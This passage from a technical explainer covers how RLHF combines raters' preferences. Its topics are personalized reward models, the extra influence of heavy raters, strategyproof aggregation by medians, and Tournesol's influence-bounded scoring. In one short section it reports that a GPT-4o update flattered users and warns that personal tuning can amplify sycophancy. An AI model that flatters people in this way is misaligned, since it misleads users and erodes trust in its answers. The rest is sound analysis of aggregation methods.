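A gain of 10 points from four examples is surprising, given how badly personal weights did in the simulation with similarly few examples. Requiring the weights to form a mixture may help, since it keeps a new rater's scores from straying far on little evidence. Better shared features may account for part of the gain. Giving all new raters the same average weights would separate the effect of the features from that of the personal weights. Accuracy rose as the researchers used more examples from each new rater, so the personal weights must have contributed something.

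The number of comparisons needed thus depends on the method and the data. With *P-GenRM* (2026), another personalized reward model, accuracy rose from 59.8 percent with one comparison per person to 64.6 percent with two and 72.7 percent with three, then leveled off at 72.5 percent with four. But predicting choices between ready-made answers is easier than judging how well an answer suits someone. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalized answers.

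### What heavy raters still control

Personal weights stop heavy raters from simply outvoting everyone else. In the example with 200 raters, the twenty heavy raters' taste for blunt criticism would mostly affect their own weights, and someone who preferred gentle criticism could get it. But heavy raters could still shape the features and the average that a developer falls back on for people with little data.

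A few choices are weak evidence of a person's taste, so a developer can combine each rater's own estimate with the average for all raters. As a rough rule, the rater's own data should get a weight of n / (n + c), where n is the number of comparisons and c is the noise in one comparison divided by the variance in taste between people. Movva and colleagues estimated how much Community Alignment's raters differ on the most divisive feature, whether an answer uses paragraphs or bulleted lists. Their estimate implies that c is about 23, which would give a rater's own data a weight of 31 percent after 10 comparisons, 75 percent after 67 and 98 percent after 1,000.

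Suppose this rule also applies to blunt and gentle criticism, and a light rater has picked the gentle answer in seven of ten comparisons. Those choices alone imply a score gap of −0.85, where a negative number favours the gentle answer. An average that counts every comparison equally is +0.49, which gives a combined estimate of about +0.08, so the rater's personal reward model would still slightly favour blunt criticism. An average that counts every person equally is −0.66, which gives a combined estimate of −0.72. Calculating the average therefore still requires a choice between counting comparisons and counting people.

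Relying on the average still makes sense for most light raters, because weights based on five comparisons alone did worse than a single reward model in the simulation. But relying on the average disadvantages light raters with unusual tastes.

Heavy raters can also influence which features the network learns. Suppose it has room for one more feature. One for tone would reduce each heavy rater's average loss by 0.05, while one for religious content would reduce everyone else's by 0.10. With equal weight per comparison, the tone feature reduces the total loss by 0.04 (80 percent of 0.05) and the religion feature by only 0.02 (20 percent of 0.10), so training favours tone. With equal weight per person, the reductions are 0.005 (10 percent of 0.05) and 0.09 (90 percent of 0.10), so training favours religion. If the network never learns a feature for religious content, the model can't learn a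 new rater's preference about it, even from a thousand comparisons.

Bose and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every rater equal weight when learning the shared features. Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who all supplied about the same amount of data, so their experiments couldn't reveal the problem.

Their theory does favour spreading the work among more people. For m raters who make n comparisons each, the main term in their bound on the reward model's error is proportional to

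√((V_within / n + V_between) / m)

V_within measures how much the model's loss varies between comparisons by the same person, and V_between how much the average loss varies between people. Collecting more comparisons per person reduces only the part of the bound that comes from V_within. If the two variances are equal, 600 people making 10 comparisons each give a bound about a third as large as 60 people making 100 each. For the same total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest with one per rater, but that is too little data to estimate each rater's personal weights.

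The way training works suggests that heavy raters influence the average and the features, but no published study seems to break down accuracy by how active each rater was in a real dataset. Researchers often leave out the least active raters. Bose and colleagues dropped Reddit raters with fewer than 50 comparisons and PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations. Movva and colleagues estimated personal weights only for the more active half of Community Alignment's raters.

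The closest evidence comes from *PAFO* (2026), which found that three personalized reward models were less accurate for people whose preferences had little support in the data. These people may have rare tastes, or may have made few or inconsistent comparisons, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rating less.

Other kinds of data may help reward models learn light raters' preferences. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements each person's comparisons with a shared pool of unrated answers. The method in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses a profile of each person, such as their past reviews, instead of comparisons. It performed about as well as a leading method that learns from comparisons.

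### Questions that still need one answer

Barreto and colleagues explain the benefit of personal reward models with a game. A player picks one of two answers, and then a randomly chosen person judges it. The player's best strategy is to pick the more popular answer every time. But if the player learns who the judge is before picking, the player can give each person the answer they prefer. Among the 200 raters, the player can satisfy at most 66 percent in the first version of the game and all of them in the second.

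The second version works only if each answer goes to one person whose tastes the developer knows. A new user has no record, so the developer must choose a default. Most Arena voters cast only a few votes, so they would also get something close to the default. By the rough rule above, a person's own data would count for only 12 percent after three comparisons.

Some answers have many readers. If a public agency uses a chatbot to write a page about inheritance law, everyone sees the same page, so the agency can't adjust how blunt it is for each reader. Refusals can also affect people who never see the conversation. Someone who asks how to poison a neighbour may strongly prefer a helpful answer, but the weights a reward model learned for that person shouldn't decide whether the chatbot answers.

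In all these cases, developers still need a rule for combining conflicting preferences, such as counting people equally or protecting the worst-off group, as MaxMin-RLHF does. With personal reward models, fewer questions depend on such a rule, but some of the most contested ones still do.

### Flattery, isolation and limits on personalization

Personal tuning may also encourage sycophancy, reinforce existing views and contribute to echo chambers, Barreto and colleagues warn. RLHF could amplify one person's preferences just as it amplifies a majority's, so someone with a mild preference for agreeable answers could end up with a model that almost always agrees with them.

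A shared reward model doesn't prevent flattery. After an OpenAI update, GPT-4o flattered users in general, including those who disliked flattery. Weights learned for each person could at least spare those who consistently choose frank answers.

Developers can also limit what they personalize. Movva and colleagues adjusted their predictions only for a rater's preference between paragraphs and lists. They estimated that 18 percent of raters preferred paragraphs, while most preferred lists. With 16 conversations per person, this adjustment improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by up to 1.1 percent. The benefit was small, but adjusting for this preference is unlikely to trap anyone in an echo chamber. Zhang and colleagues likewise say it is important to consider personalization "with bounds", and don't recommend tuning models to every preference.

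Such limits are harder to set when a network learns its own features, because the features don't come with names and one of them may mix politics with style. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for agreed qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. A developer could give these the same weights for everyone:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · φ(x, y) + v · ψ(x, y)

Here ψ measures the agreed qualities, and v is their weight, which no user can change. Suppose a flattering falsehood scores 1 point lower than the truth on accuracy. If personal taste can add at most 2 points to its score, any v above 2 keeps it below the truth. The developer must cap the effect of personal taste, because a strong enough preference could otherwise outweigh any fixed v. Somebody must also choose v and the qualities in ψ, and those choices apply to everyone.

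Another safeguard is to use personal weights only to choose among answers that a shared language model has already written. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues had their reward model choose from up to 40 answers to each prompt. If all the candidates are accurate and ethical, the choice mainly affects matters of taste, such as style. But the shared model has usually had its own preference tuning, so the raters behind that tuning still influence which answers are available.

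## A median across raters that limits what misreporting can gain

A developer who must give everyone the same answer has to combine the raters' preferences. Raters who know how the developer does this may get a result they like better by giving false judgements. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, therefore treats the collection of preference data as mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that still work when people try to exploit them.

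In the three-answer example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, most raters like A far better than B or C, but pooled training ranks B first, with a win rate of 65 percent against 60 percent for A. A's supporters could change this by lying about how they rank B and C, two answers that hardly matter to them. If slightly more than a sixth of them falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate would drop below 60 percent and A would come first.

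A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain in this way, whatever the other raters do. Let Jᵢ(π) be the average utility that rater i gets from a model π. Let Dᵢ be the rater's honest comparisons, D′ᵢ any others the rater could have made, and D₋ᵢ everyone else's. The method turns comparisons into a model, and it is strategyproof if, for every rater,

Jᵢ(π(Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ)) ≥ Jᵢ(π(D′ᵢ, D₋ᵢ))

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that existing methods fail this test and propose one that nearly passes it. Like Wojtowicz and colleagues, they assume linear tastes. They write rater i's utility as θᵢ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) lists the d features of answer y to prompt x, and θᵢ is the weight rater i gives each feature. A rater misreports by choosing between answers as someone with a different θ would.

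MaxMin-RLHF, which optimizes for whichever group is worst off, is one of the methods that fail. In the paper's example, each group is a single rater. Rater 1 cares only about the first of two features, and rater 2 cares equally about both.

| | Features | Rater 1's true utility | Rater 2's true utility | Utility rater 1 pretends to get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
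| Answer B | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, MaxMin-RLHF chooses A, because the worse-off rater gets 0.5 from A and 0.375 from B. But rater 1 can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. A then seems worthless to rater 1, so the method switches to B and rater 1's true utility rises to 0.75. If the model can mix the two answers, it gives B 57 percent of the time, and rater 1 still gains.

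### A lie about a feature nobody values

A lie can hurt the other raters far more than it helps the rater who tells it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for an earlier method that estimates each rater's tastes separately and then maximizes total utility. The following numbers fit their construction.

Suppose ten of eleven raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1. The eleventh cares only about rhyme, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares how many semicolons an answer has. Answer A scores 0.990 on accuracy and zero on rhyme and semicolons. Answer B scores zero on accuracy, 0.1 on rhyme and 0.995 on semicolons. If everyone reports honestly, A totals 0.990 and B totals 0.1, so the developer chooses A.

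Suppose the eleventh rater pretends to care only about semicolons, with a weight of 1. B's reported total becomes 0.995, and the developer chooses B. The eleventh rater gains 0.1, while the other ten lose everything they had. If B scored lower on rhyme, the loss could be arbitrarily close to total.

The rater doesn't have to state a weight, only to choose the answer that scores 1 point higher on semicolons 73 percent of the time. An honest rater with a weight of 0.1 would choose an answer that scores 1 point higher on accuracy only 52 percent of the time.

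The lie works here because the eleventh rater claims a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. Rescaling every rater's weights to the same overall size would stop this lie from working, but it would not make the method strategyproof. With the two answers in the table above, if rater 2 cares only about the second feature, rater 1 would still switch the choice from A to B by pretending to dislike that feature, even after rescaling.

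### Why a strategyproof method can do badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of raters and welfare is their average utility. With 40 raters, the number used for InstructGPT, that limit is 2.5 percent.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. Under the theorem, if a voting rule always picks one winner and could pick any of at least three candidates, then either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting or the rule is a dictatorship that always follows the same voter.

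To apply the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer to a single prompt, and each voter becomes a rater. A rater gets a utility of 1 from their favourite answer, very slightly less from their second choice and almost nothing from the others. If no rater can manipulate the training method, no voter can manipulate the corresponding voting rule, so by the theorem the method must either follow one rater or never choose more than two of the answers.

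Suppose the method always follows rater 1, who ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The method chooses A, which gives the raters a total utility of about 1, while B would have given them about k. A method that always chooses from the same two answers can do even worse, because every rater might prefer a third.

A lottery among raters doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose every rater has a different favourite but the same second choice. The lottery picks an answer that only one person likes, so the total is again about 1, while the shared second choice would have given about k.

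In these examples, the model can give one answer more often only by giving the others less often. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming that features don't compete like this.

### One vote per rater on each feature

Let z(π) be the list of average feature values in the answers that model π gives, where each average can range from −1 to 1. Suppose also that for every combination of values in that range, some model achieves it, so that making answers blunter, for example, never forces them to be longer or less accurate. Each feature can then be considered separately. A rater with a positive weight on bluntness wants its average to be 1, and a rater with a negative weight wants it to be −1.

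The table shows three raters' weights on bluntness. Raters 1 and 2 prefer gentle answers, and rater 3 prefers blunt ones.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 3 is honest | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.17 | −0.5 |
| Rater 3 exaggerates | −1 | −0.5 | 4 | 0.83 | −0.5 |

A developer who uses the mean would make the model gentle in the first case and blunt in the second, so rater 3 gains by exaggerating. The median stays at −0.5 however large a number rater 3 reports. Rater 2 could make the median positive by pretending to like bluntness, but that would produce a blunt model, which rater 2 doesn't want.

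In practice, the developer sees comparisons and has to estimate the weights. The proposed algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), does this in four steps:

1. For each rater i, find the weights θ̂ᵢ that make the rater's n comparisons most probable under the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Around θ̂ᵢ, mark out a confidence region of all the weights θ that fit the comparisons reasonably well. These satisfy (θ − θ̂ᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ (θ − θ̂ᵢ) ≤ f², where f is roughly √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).
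3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median separately for each feature. Do this for every possible selection, and collect the results in a set M.
4. Choose the model π whose lowest score μ · z(π), over all the medians μ in M, is as high as possible.

In step 2, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantees fail. For the answers that rater i compared, the matrix Σᵢ records how much they differed on each feature and which features differed together. The region is narrow for features that varied a lot and wide for those that barely varied.

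Step 4 makes the algorithm pessimistic. If the median weight on bluntness could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the model becomes as blunt as possible. If the range is −0.3 to 0.5, either extreme might be a mistake, so the model keeps bluntness at zero.

### What the algorithm guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, misreporting can raise rater i's average utility by no more than

c · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

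Here c is a constant, and κᵢ measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover the ways a model could behave. κᵢ is the largest value of √(zᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ z) over all possible models. If everyone's comparisons cover the features equally well, quadrupling the number of comparisons from each rater roughly halves this limit.

If the developer knew everyone's weights exactly, raters would gain nothing by misreporting. When the weights are estimated, raters still have a small incentive to misreport. Suppose a rater's true weight on bluntness is 0.2 and the margin of error is 0.3. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether the rater likes bluntness, so the algorithm may leave the model neutral. The rater can remove the doubt by acting as if the weight were 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their welfare guarantee still holds when raters exaggerate in the direction of their true preference.

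That second guarantee limits how far average utility can fall below the best possible. With the same probability, the shortfall is at most

c · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + c · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour, for the rater whose comparisons cover it worst. The first term allows for the difference between the median and the mean, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second allows for errors in estimating each rater's weights.

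The second term grows with the number of raters, so if k doubles, each person must make four times as many comparisons to keep the term the same. Fewer comparisons are probably enough, because the median on any one feature can't be off by more than the largest error in an individual rater's weight, whereas the proof adds up the errors of all k raters.

### A minority that cares more

If rater 3 in the table really had a weight of 4, making the model blunt would give the three raters a total utility of 2.5, and making it gentle would give them −2.5. The median would still make it gentle, because it ignores the size of rater 3's weight. This prevents rater 3 from gaining by exaggerating, but it also means the median can't respond when the weight is genuine.

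Adding more raters doesn't solve this problem. With a million copies of each of these three people, the mean would still be 0.83 and the median −0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that their algorithm approaches the best possible model as raters and comparisons increase, but their proof assumes that the median of many raters' weights approaches their mean. This holds when tastes are spread symmetrically around the mean, but not when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. The first term of the welfare guarantee therefore needs a condition on how tastes are distributed, beyond the paper's assumption that extreme weights are rare.

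Whether a developer should use a median that ignores how strongly raters feel depends on the question. It may be reasonable to ignore strong feelings about bluntness in order to stop raters from exaggerating. Ignoring strong feelings is harder to justify if the majority mildly enjoys a kind of joke that a small group finds degrading. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare would protect that group, but it would give people a reason to exaggerate how much the joke hurts them.

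### What heavy raters lose and keep

The median gives every rater, heavy or not, one vote on each feature. In the opening example, 132 of the 200 raters prefer gentle criticism and 68 prefer blunt criticism. If the developer knows the raters' weights well enough, the median favours gentle criticism no matter how many comparisons the twenty heavy raters supply. At least 33 of the 132 would have to change sides for it to favour blunt criticism.

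Extra comparisons still make a rater's estimate more precise. The margin of error is about six times smaller with 4,000 comparisons than with 111. The heavy raters can't win alone, because the algorithm makes the model blunt only if more than half of all raters clearly prefer bluntness. But if the other 180 raters made too few comparisons to show which side they are on, the median could be positive or negative, and the model stays neutral instead of becoming gentle as the majority wanted.

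Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming, for simplicity, that every rater makes n comparisons, but real pools are rarely so even. A developer could exclude raters with too few comparisons to estimate their weights, such as most Arena voters, or group them with similar raters, but either choice would again give more influence to people who rate a lot. Counting people also requires identifying them, because someone with five accounts would otherwise get five votes.

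The median doesn't always guarantee a strong limit on how far any one rater can move the result. In the three-rater example, rater 2 alone can move the median anywhere between −1 and 1. The same can happen in a large pool if all the other raters are evenly split between two extremes. Tournesol uses a modified median partly to limit such jumps.

### When pooled training is strategyproof too

Wojtowicz and colleagues found that pooled training is itself strategyproof under certain conditions, which seems to contradict the finding that existing methods can be manipulated. The two findings differ in whether raters choose with some randomness.

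Suppose a rater gets 1 more unit of utility from blunt criticism than from gentle criticism. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this rater would honestly pick the blunt answer 73 percent of the time. Always picking it raises the blunt answer's share of that rater's comparisons by 27 percentage points. For a heavy rater with 4 percent of the data, this adds about 1.1 points to the overall share for blunt answers. For one of the other 180 raters, it adds 0.03 points. Every rater gains a little by exaggerating, and a heavy rater gains 36 times as much as one of the others. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when choices are noisy, every rater with any weight in the pool can gain by exaggerating.

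If honest raters always pick the answer they prefer, they cannot exaggerate that preference. They can only misreport it by reversing a choice, which moves the model away from what they want. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as raters become more decisive. Someone who gets 5 more units of utility from one answer than from the other already picks it 99.3 percent of the time, so exaggerating can raise that share by at most 0.7 percentage points.

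The limit of 1/k doesn't rule this out, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to choices among three or more candidates. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat each pair of answers as a separate vote. They prove that voting pair by pair is strategyproof under any rule that follows unanimous votes and never makes an answer less likely because it gained a vote. Majority voting with one vote per person meets both conditions. It closely resembles the median, since the median of votes recorded as −1 and 1 is the majority's choice.

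A strategyproof rule can still weight people very unequally, as pooled training does. The theorem also requires that the weight given to a rater not depend on what the rater does, but in pooled training that weight depends on how much they rate. A heavy rater who made 8,000 comparisons instead of 4,000 would raise their share of the data from 4 to 7.7 percent while answering honestly. The median removes most of the incentive to rate more, because extra comparisons only make the estimate of a rater's weights more precise.

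Pair-by-pair voting can also ignore a minority's strong preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a lottery among raters, their main example of such voting, can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare when a few people feel strongly and most weakly prefer the opposite. They didn't find this pattern in any of their four datasets. In two of them, on who should receive donated kidneys and surplus food, people mostly agreed about which features were good and differed in how much they cared.

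### Raters who want influence for its own sake

A median can fail when raters care about how much weight they receive. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider raters who return over many rounds and want as much weight as possible. Each rater reports the probability that one answer is better than another, and the developer later learns which answer customers preferred. If the developer follows the median report, each rater wants to give that report. Hao and Duan show that the raters may then all report the same arbitrary number, whatever they believe.

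They propose adjusting each rater's weight after every round:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0, and α sets how quickly weights change. Suppose a rater believes there is a 70 percent chance that customers will prefer an answer. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 1 gives 0.30, so the rater can expect to keep more weight by reporting honestly.

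The rule encourages raters to forecast honestly, but it no longer collects their own preferences. A rater who likes blunt criticism and reports that taste will lose influence if most customers prefer gentle criticism. The same question then arises about whose preferences count among customers, because heavy users could dominate the customer reactions as well.

### From theorems to language models

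Neither Kleine Buening and colleagues nor Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned a language model with their strategyproof methods. Hao and Duan ran a simulation with DPO and summaries of Reddit posts, but they generated the raters' preferences and the customers' choices at random. The simulation showed that their rule shifts weight toward more accurate raters, but it did not show that the rule improves a model for real people. None of the three papers measures how often real raters misreport.

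To use the median on a real model, a developer would first need a list of features, and the choice of list can change the result. Suppose one rater gives directness a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0, a second does the reverse, and a third gives both a weight of 0. The median weight on each feature is zero, so the model favours neither. But the developer could instead describe the same answers by the sum of directness and warmth and the difference between them. Two of the three raters prefer a higher sum, so the median weight on the sum is positive and the model favours answers that are both direct and warm. A reward model that learns its own features could learn either description, and both would predict the raters' choices equally well.

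Many features also conflict, contrary to the assumption behind the guarantees. A model can't make an answer both more detailed and much shorter, so a rater who wants short answers might gain by misreporting how much detail they want.

The algorithm leaves out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Including it would give raters another incentive to exaggerate, because a larger median would then move the model further. If three raters' weights on a feature are −1, 0.5 and 3, the middle rater could claim a weight of 3 and raise the median from 0.5 to 3. This would move the model further in the direction that rater likes, at the expense of the rater who dislikes the feature.

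## Tournesol, a public rating system that limits each contributor's influence

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos, and it combines their judgements with a modified median. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) argue in *Tournesol* that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, because anyone who can add false data can steer it. They therefore set out to collect human judgements that are hard to manipulate, first for recommending videos and eventually for training other systems, including language models.

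On Tournesol, a volunteer picks two videos and moves a slider toward the one they think deserves a wider audience. Nine optional sliders cover qualities such as reliability and clarity. In the early data, a few volunteers supplied most of the ratings and most supplied very few, so Tournesol has heavy raters, as preference datasets do.

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that has calculated Tournesol's scores since September 2023. By the time of the paper, over 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. On average, each user had made about 19 comparisons, and each video had appeared in only about 11. The project is still active, and in May 2026 it updated the browser extension that shows its recommendations on YouTube.

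### From comparisons to a public score

Solidago works in six steps:

1. **Trust.** Each account gets a trust score from 0 to 1, based on its email address and on other users who vouch for it.
2. **Voting rights.** For each video, the software turns trust into a voting weight of at most 1. Judgements that a user keeps private get half the weight, because outsiders can't audit them.
3. **Personal scores.** A version of the Bradley-Terry model that accepts graded answers turns each user's comparisons into scores for the videos that user compared. It also estimates a margin of error for each score.
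4. **Common scale.** An algorithm called Mehestan adjusts for users who express the same opinion with larger or smaller numbers.
5. **Combination.** The modified median combines all users' scores for a video into one score, s.
6. **Display.** The website shows 100 · s / √(1 + s²), which always lies between −100 and 100. Tournesol doesn't recommend videos that score below 20.

Unlike pooled training, which mixes everyone's comparisons from the start, Solidago doesn't combine users' scores until the fifth step. A user's thousandth comparison therefore makes that user's own scores more precise but doesn't add another vote.

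### How far one person can move a score

The fifth step has an influence bound, a guaranteed limit on how far any one person can move the result. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, call this kind of guarantee Lipschitz resilience. Let s be a video's combined score, and s₋ᵢ the score it would have without person i, whose voting weight is wᵢ. The guarantee is

|s − s₋ᵢ| ≤ L · wᵢ

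for a fixed number L, however many ratings the person gives and however extreme they are. The limits add up, so ten people with full weight can together move the score by at most 10L. Someone who switches from one extreme to the other can move it by up to 2L, because each extreme may lie L away from the score without that person.

An ordinary mean has no such limit, because a single rating can move it by any amount if the rating is extreme enough. The median resists a single extreme rating when many people have rated a video, but if only one person has, the median is whatever that person chose. An attacker can look for videos that nobody else has rated, and with 35,000 videos there may be many.

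The remedy is the quadratically regularized median. It chooses the z that minimizes

z² / (2L) + Σᵢ wᵢ · |z − xᵢ|

where xᵢ is person i's score. One can think of the terms as forces. Each person pulls z toward xᵢ with a force of wᵢ, whatever the distance, while the first term pulls z back toward zero with a force of z/L. The forces balance when z equals L times the difference between the total weight of people above z and the total weight of people below it, unless z first reaches somebody's score and stops there. Adding one person changes that balance by at most wᵢ, so z moves by at most L · wᵢ.

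The table uses L = 1 and gives everyone a weight of 1.

| Scores | Mean | Median | Regularized median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine people give 0, one gives 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One person gives 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Nine people give 100 | 100 | 100 | 9 |
| 200 people give 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the first row, the nine people at zero easily keep the result there. In the second, the lone voter pulls with a force of 1, and the pull back toward zero matches it at z = 1. The drawback appears in the third row, where nine people agree completely and the rule still returns a score far below theirs.

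Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa (2026), in *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces*, point out that when scores have no maximum, no rule that limits each voter's influence to a fixed amount L can always return a unanimous score exactly. Removing one voter moves the result by at most L, and with no voters the result is the default of zero. Nine voters can therefore move the result at most 9L from zero, even if they all give a higher score.

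Tournesol uses L = 0.1. Two people can raise a video's score to at most 0.2, which the website displays as 19.6, so a video needs at least three people to be recommended. Hoang and colleagues also considered 0.05 and 0.2. They feared that 0.05 would keep a video's score near zero unless a very large number of people had scored it. With 0.2, three people could raise a displayed score above 40.

Volunteers mostly rate videos they think well of, so Solidago sets the zero score near the 15th percentile of rated videos, assuming that only 15 percent of them are worse than a random YouTube video. Tournesol also replaces the median with a similarly regularized 20th percentile, which favours videos that nearly everyone likes over videos that half the volunteers love and half hate. Hoang and colleagues tried values from the 10th to the 80th percentile on 484 frequently compared videos. The videos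 that fell the most places in the ranking were political or concerned divisive subjects such as eating meat.

### What heavy raters can still do

This rule gives the same answer as a count of people for the 200 raters in the opening example. Suppose each rater scores blunt criticism at 1 or −1, and everyone has full weight. With L = 0.1, the regularized median is −1, the score given by the 132 raters who prefer gentle criticism. It remains −1 if all twenty heavy raters leave.

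The regularized median differs from an ordinary median when opinion is evenly split. If 100 people give −1 and 100 give 1, one more voter alone determines the ordinary median but moves the regularized median only from 0 to 0.1.

Tournesol's limit also offers some protection when one person has made every comparison on a topic, as in the earlier example of inheritance disputes. Reweighting can't help there, because that rater's opinion decides the score at any weight. With the limit, the rater could move a score by only 0.1. The developer still doesn't know what other people think, but the score stays close to the default.

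The limit applies to each score separately, however. A volunteer who compares 1,000 videos can move 1,000 scores, and one who compares ten can move ten. Extra comparisons of the same video also help a little, because Solidago weakens a person's pull when the margin of error is large. If d is the distance between a person's score and the combined score, and Δ is the margin of error, the pull is at most

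wᵢ · d / √(Δ² + d²)

The pull is 32 percent of wᵢ when the margin is three times the distance, and 71 percent when the two are equal. More comparisons shrink the margin and bring the pull closer to wᵢ, but never above it. Tournesol's first version also gave people more weight on a video the more often they had compared it, with half the maximum weight after three comparisons and 75 percent after nine.

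The margin of error slightly weakens the protection against lying, because a person can increase d, and so their pull on the combined result, by claiming a more extreme score. That pull still cannot exceed wᵢ. Without the margin, a person who scores a video above the combined result pulls it upward with full force, so exaggerating gains nothing.

These measures don't correct for who chooses to contribute. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues expected young men who are comfortable with technology to be overrepresented. A thousand people with similar tastes can move a score a thousand times as far as one person. The project has considered giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but the Solidago paper warns that this would tempt malicious users to falsely claim to belong to those groups. A panel drawn from a survey company's verified records would have less of this problem.

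### People who use different scales

Before combining scores, a rating system has to make them comparable. Two reviewers who think equally well of a paper may score it differently, one as a "weak accept" and the other as a "strong accept". This is harder to correct when people rate different items, because a reviewer who gives low scores might be harsh or might have seen only bad papers.

Allouah and colleagues introduced Mehestan, which separates the two explanations by using items that several people have scored. In their example, everyone agrees about four items, but half the voters score the first three and the other half score the last three, each on their own scale.

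| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opinion | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| First half's scores | −3 | −2 | 0 | |
| Second half's scores | | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| First half, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | |
| Second half, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Second half after a shift of 0.33 | | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 isn't enough. Averaging the two rescaled rows gives 0, 0.17, 0.83 and 1, which makes the middle gap four times as large as the outer ones, although everyone considers it only twice as large. Allouah and colleagues prove that methods that rescale each person's scores independently of everyone else's have this problem in general.

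Mehestan starts with the same rescaling, then compares people's scores on the items they share, beginning with the gaps between those items. Both halves now put items 2 and 3 the same distance apart, so neither half's scores need stretching. The second half still scores both items 0.33 lower, so the algorithm shifts the two sets of scores together until they match. The gaps between the four items are then in the right proportions. Finally, the regularized median combines the adjusted scores.

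The comparisons between people are also open to attack, because someone could report odd scores to distort everyone else's scale. Mehestan therefore treats each comparison as a vote on how much to stretch or shift a person's scores, and combines these votes with another rule that limits each person's influence. That rule takes a mean after cutting off votes far from the regularized median, and it cuts off less as more people vote. Each person can affect a result through the stretching, the shifting and the final vote, so each stage uses a limit of L/7 to keep the total effect within L.

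A tight limit makes it harder to recover an opinion that everybody shares. Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers it, up to a change of scale, if every two voters have at least two items in common that they score differently, and if more than N₀ people score each item, where

N₀ = (8/L) · (largest gap between items / smallest gap)²

In the example, the largest gap in the shared opinion is 4 and the smallest is 1, so N₀ is 128 when L = 1 and 1,280 when L = 0.1. Few Tournesol videos are likely to have had that many judges. The formula gives a number that is always enough, but fewer judges will often do. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, results with L = 0.1 were only slightly less accurate than results with no limit when everyone was honest, and much more accurate when some voters submitted random scores. When each voter scored very few items, Mehestan did worse than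 simple rescaling because too few voters had items in common.

Tournesol changed Mehestan because most of its users are not active enough for these comparisons, and because comparing everyone with everyone takes too long. Solidago picks the 100 users who have compared the most videos, among those with a trust score of at least 0.1, and fits everyone else's scores to theirs. Heavy raters therefore set the scale for everyone's scores, although they can't outvote others on a video. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no security proof for the six steps combined. They also don't compare Tournesol's ranking with one that weights every comparison equally, so it is unclear how these steps affect what Tournesol recommends.

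### Caps on comparisons and differential privacy

A developer who finds this too complicated could cap how many comparisons each person contributes. Among the 200 raters, a cap of 500 would leave 10,000 comparisons from the twenty heavy raters and 20,000 from everyone else. The share of comparisons favouring the blunt answer would fall from 62 to 43 percent, so the reward model would score the gentle answer higher, as it would with any cap below 1,000. But a cap of 500 also discards 70,000 comparisons, whereas dividing each comparison's weight by the number its rater made keeps them all.

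A cap on each person's share of the data does not by itself limit their effect on a score. A rater who stays under the cap but makes all the comparisons about inheritance still decides that topic. To limit influence as well, the developer can combine the cap with a model in which each comparison has a limited effect. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, prove such a limit for a model that learns from comparisons and ratings together. As with the regularized median, a penalty pulls scores toward a default. Changing n comparisons or ratings can then move the scores by at most a constant times n. Without a cap, this limit would be 36 times as high for a rater with 4,000 comparisons as for one with 111. A cap of 111 would make the limit the same for both.

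User-level differential privacy takes another route. It comes from research on keeping personal data secret, and it requires that the finished model would be almost as likely to come out the same way if any one person's data were different. For every possible set of outcomes S, and any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data,

P(outcome in S with D) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome in S with D′)

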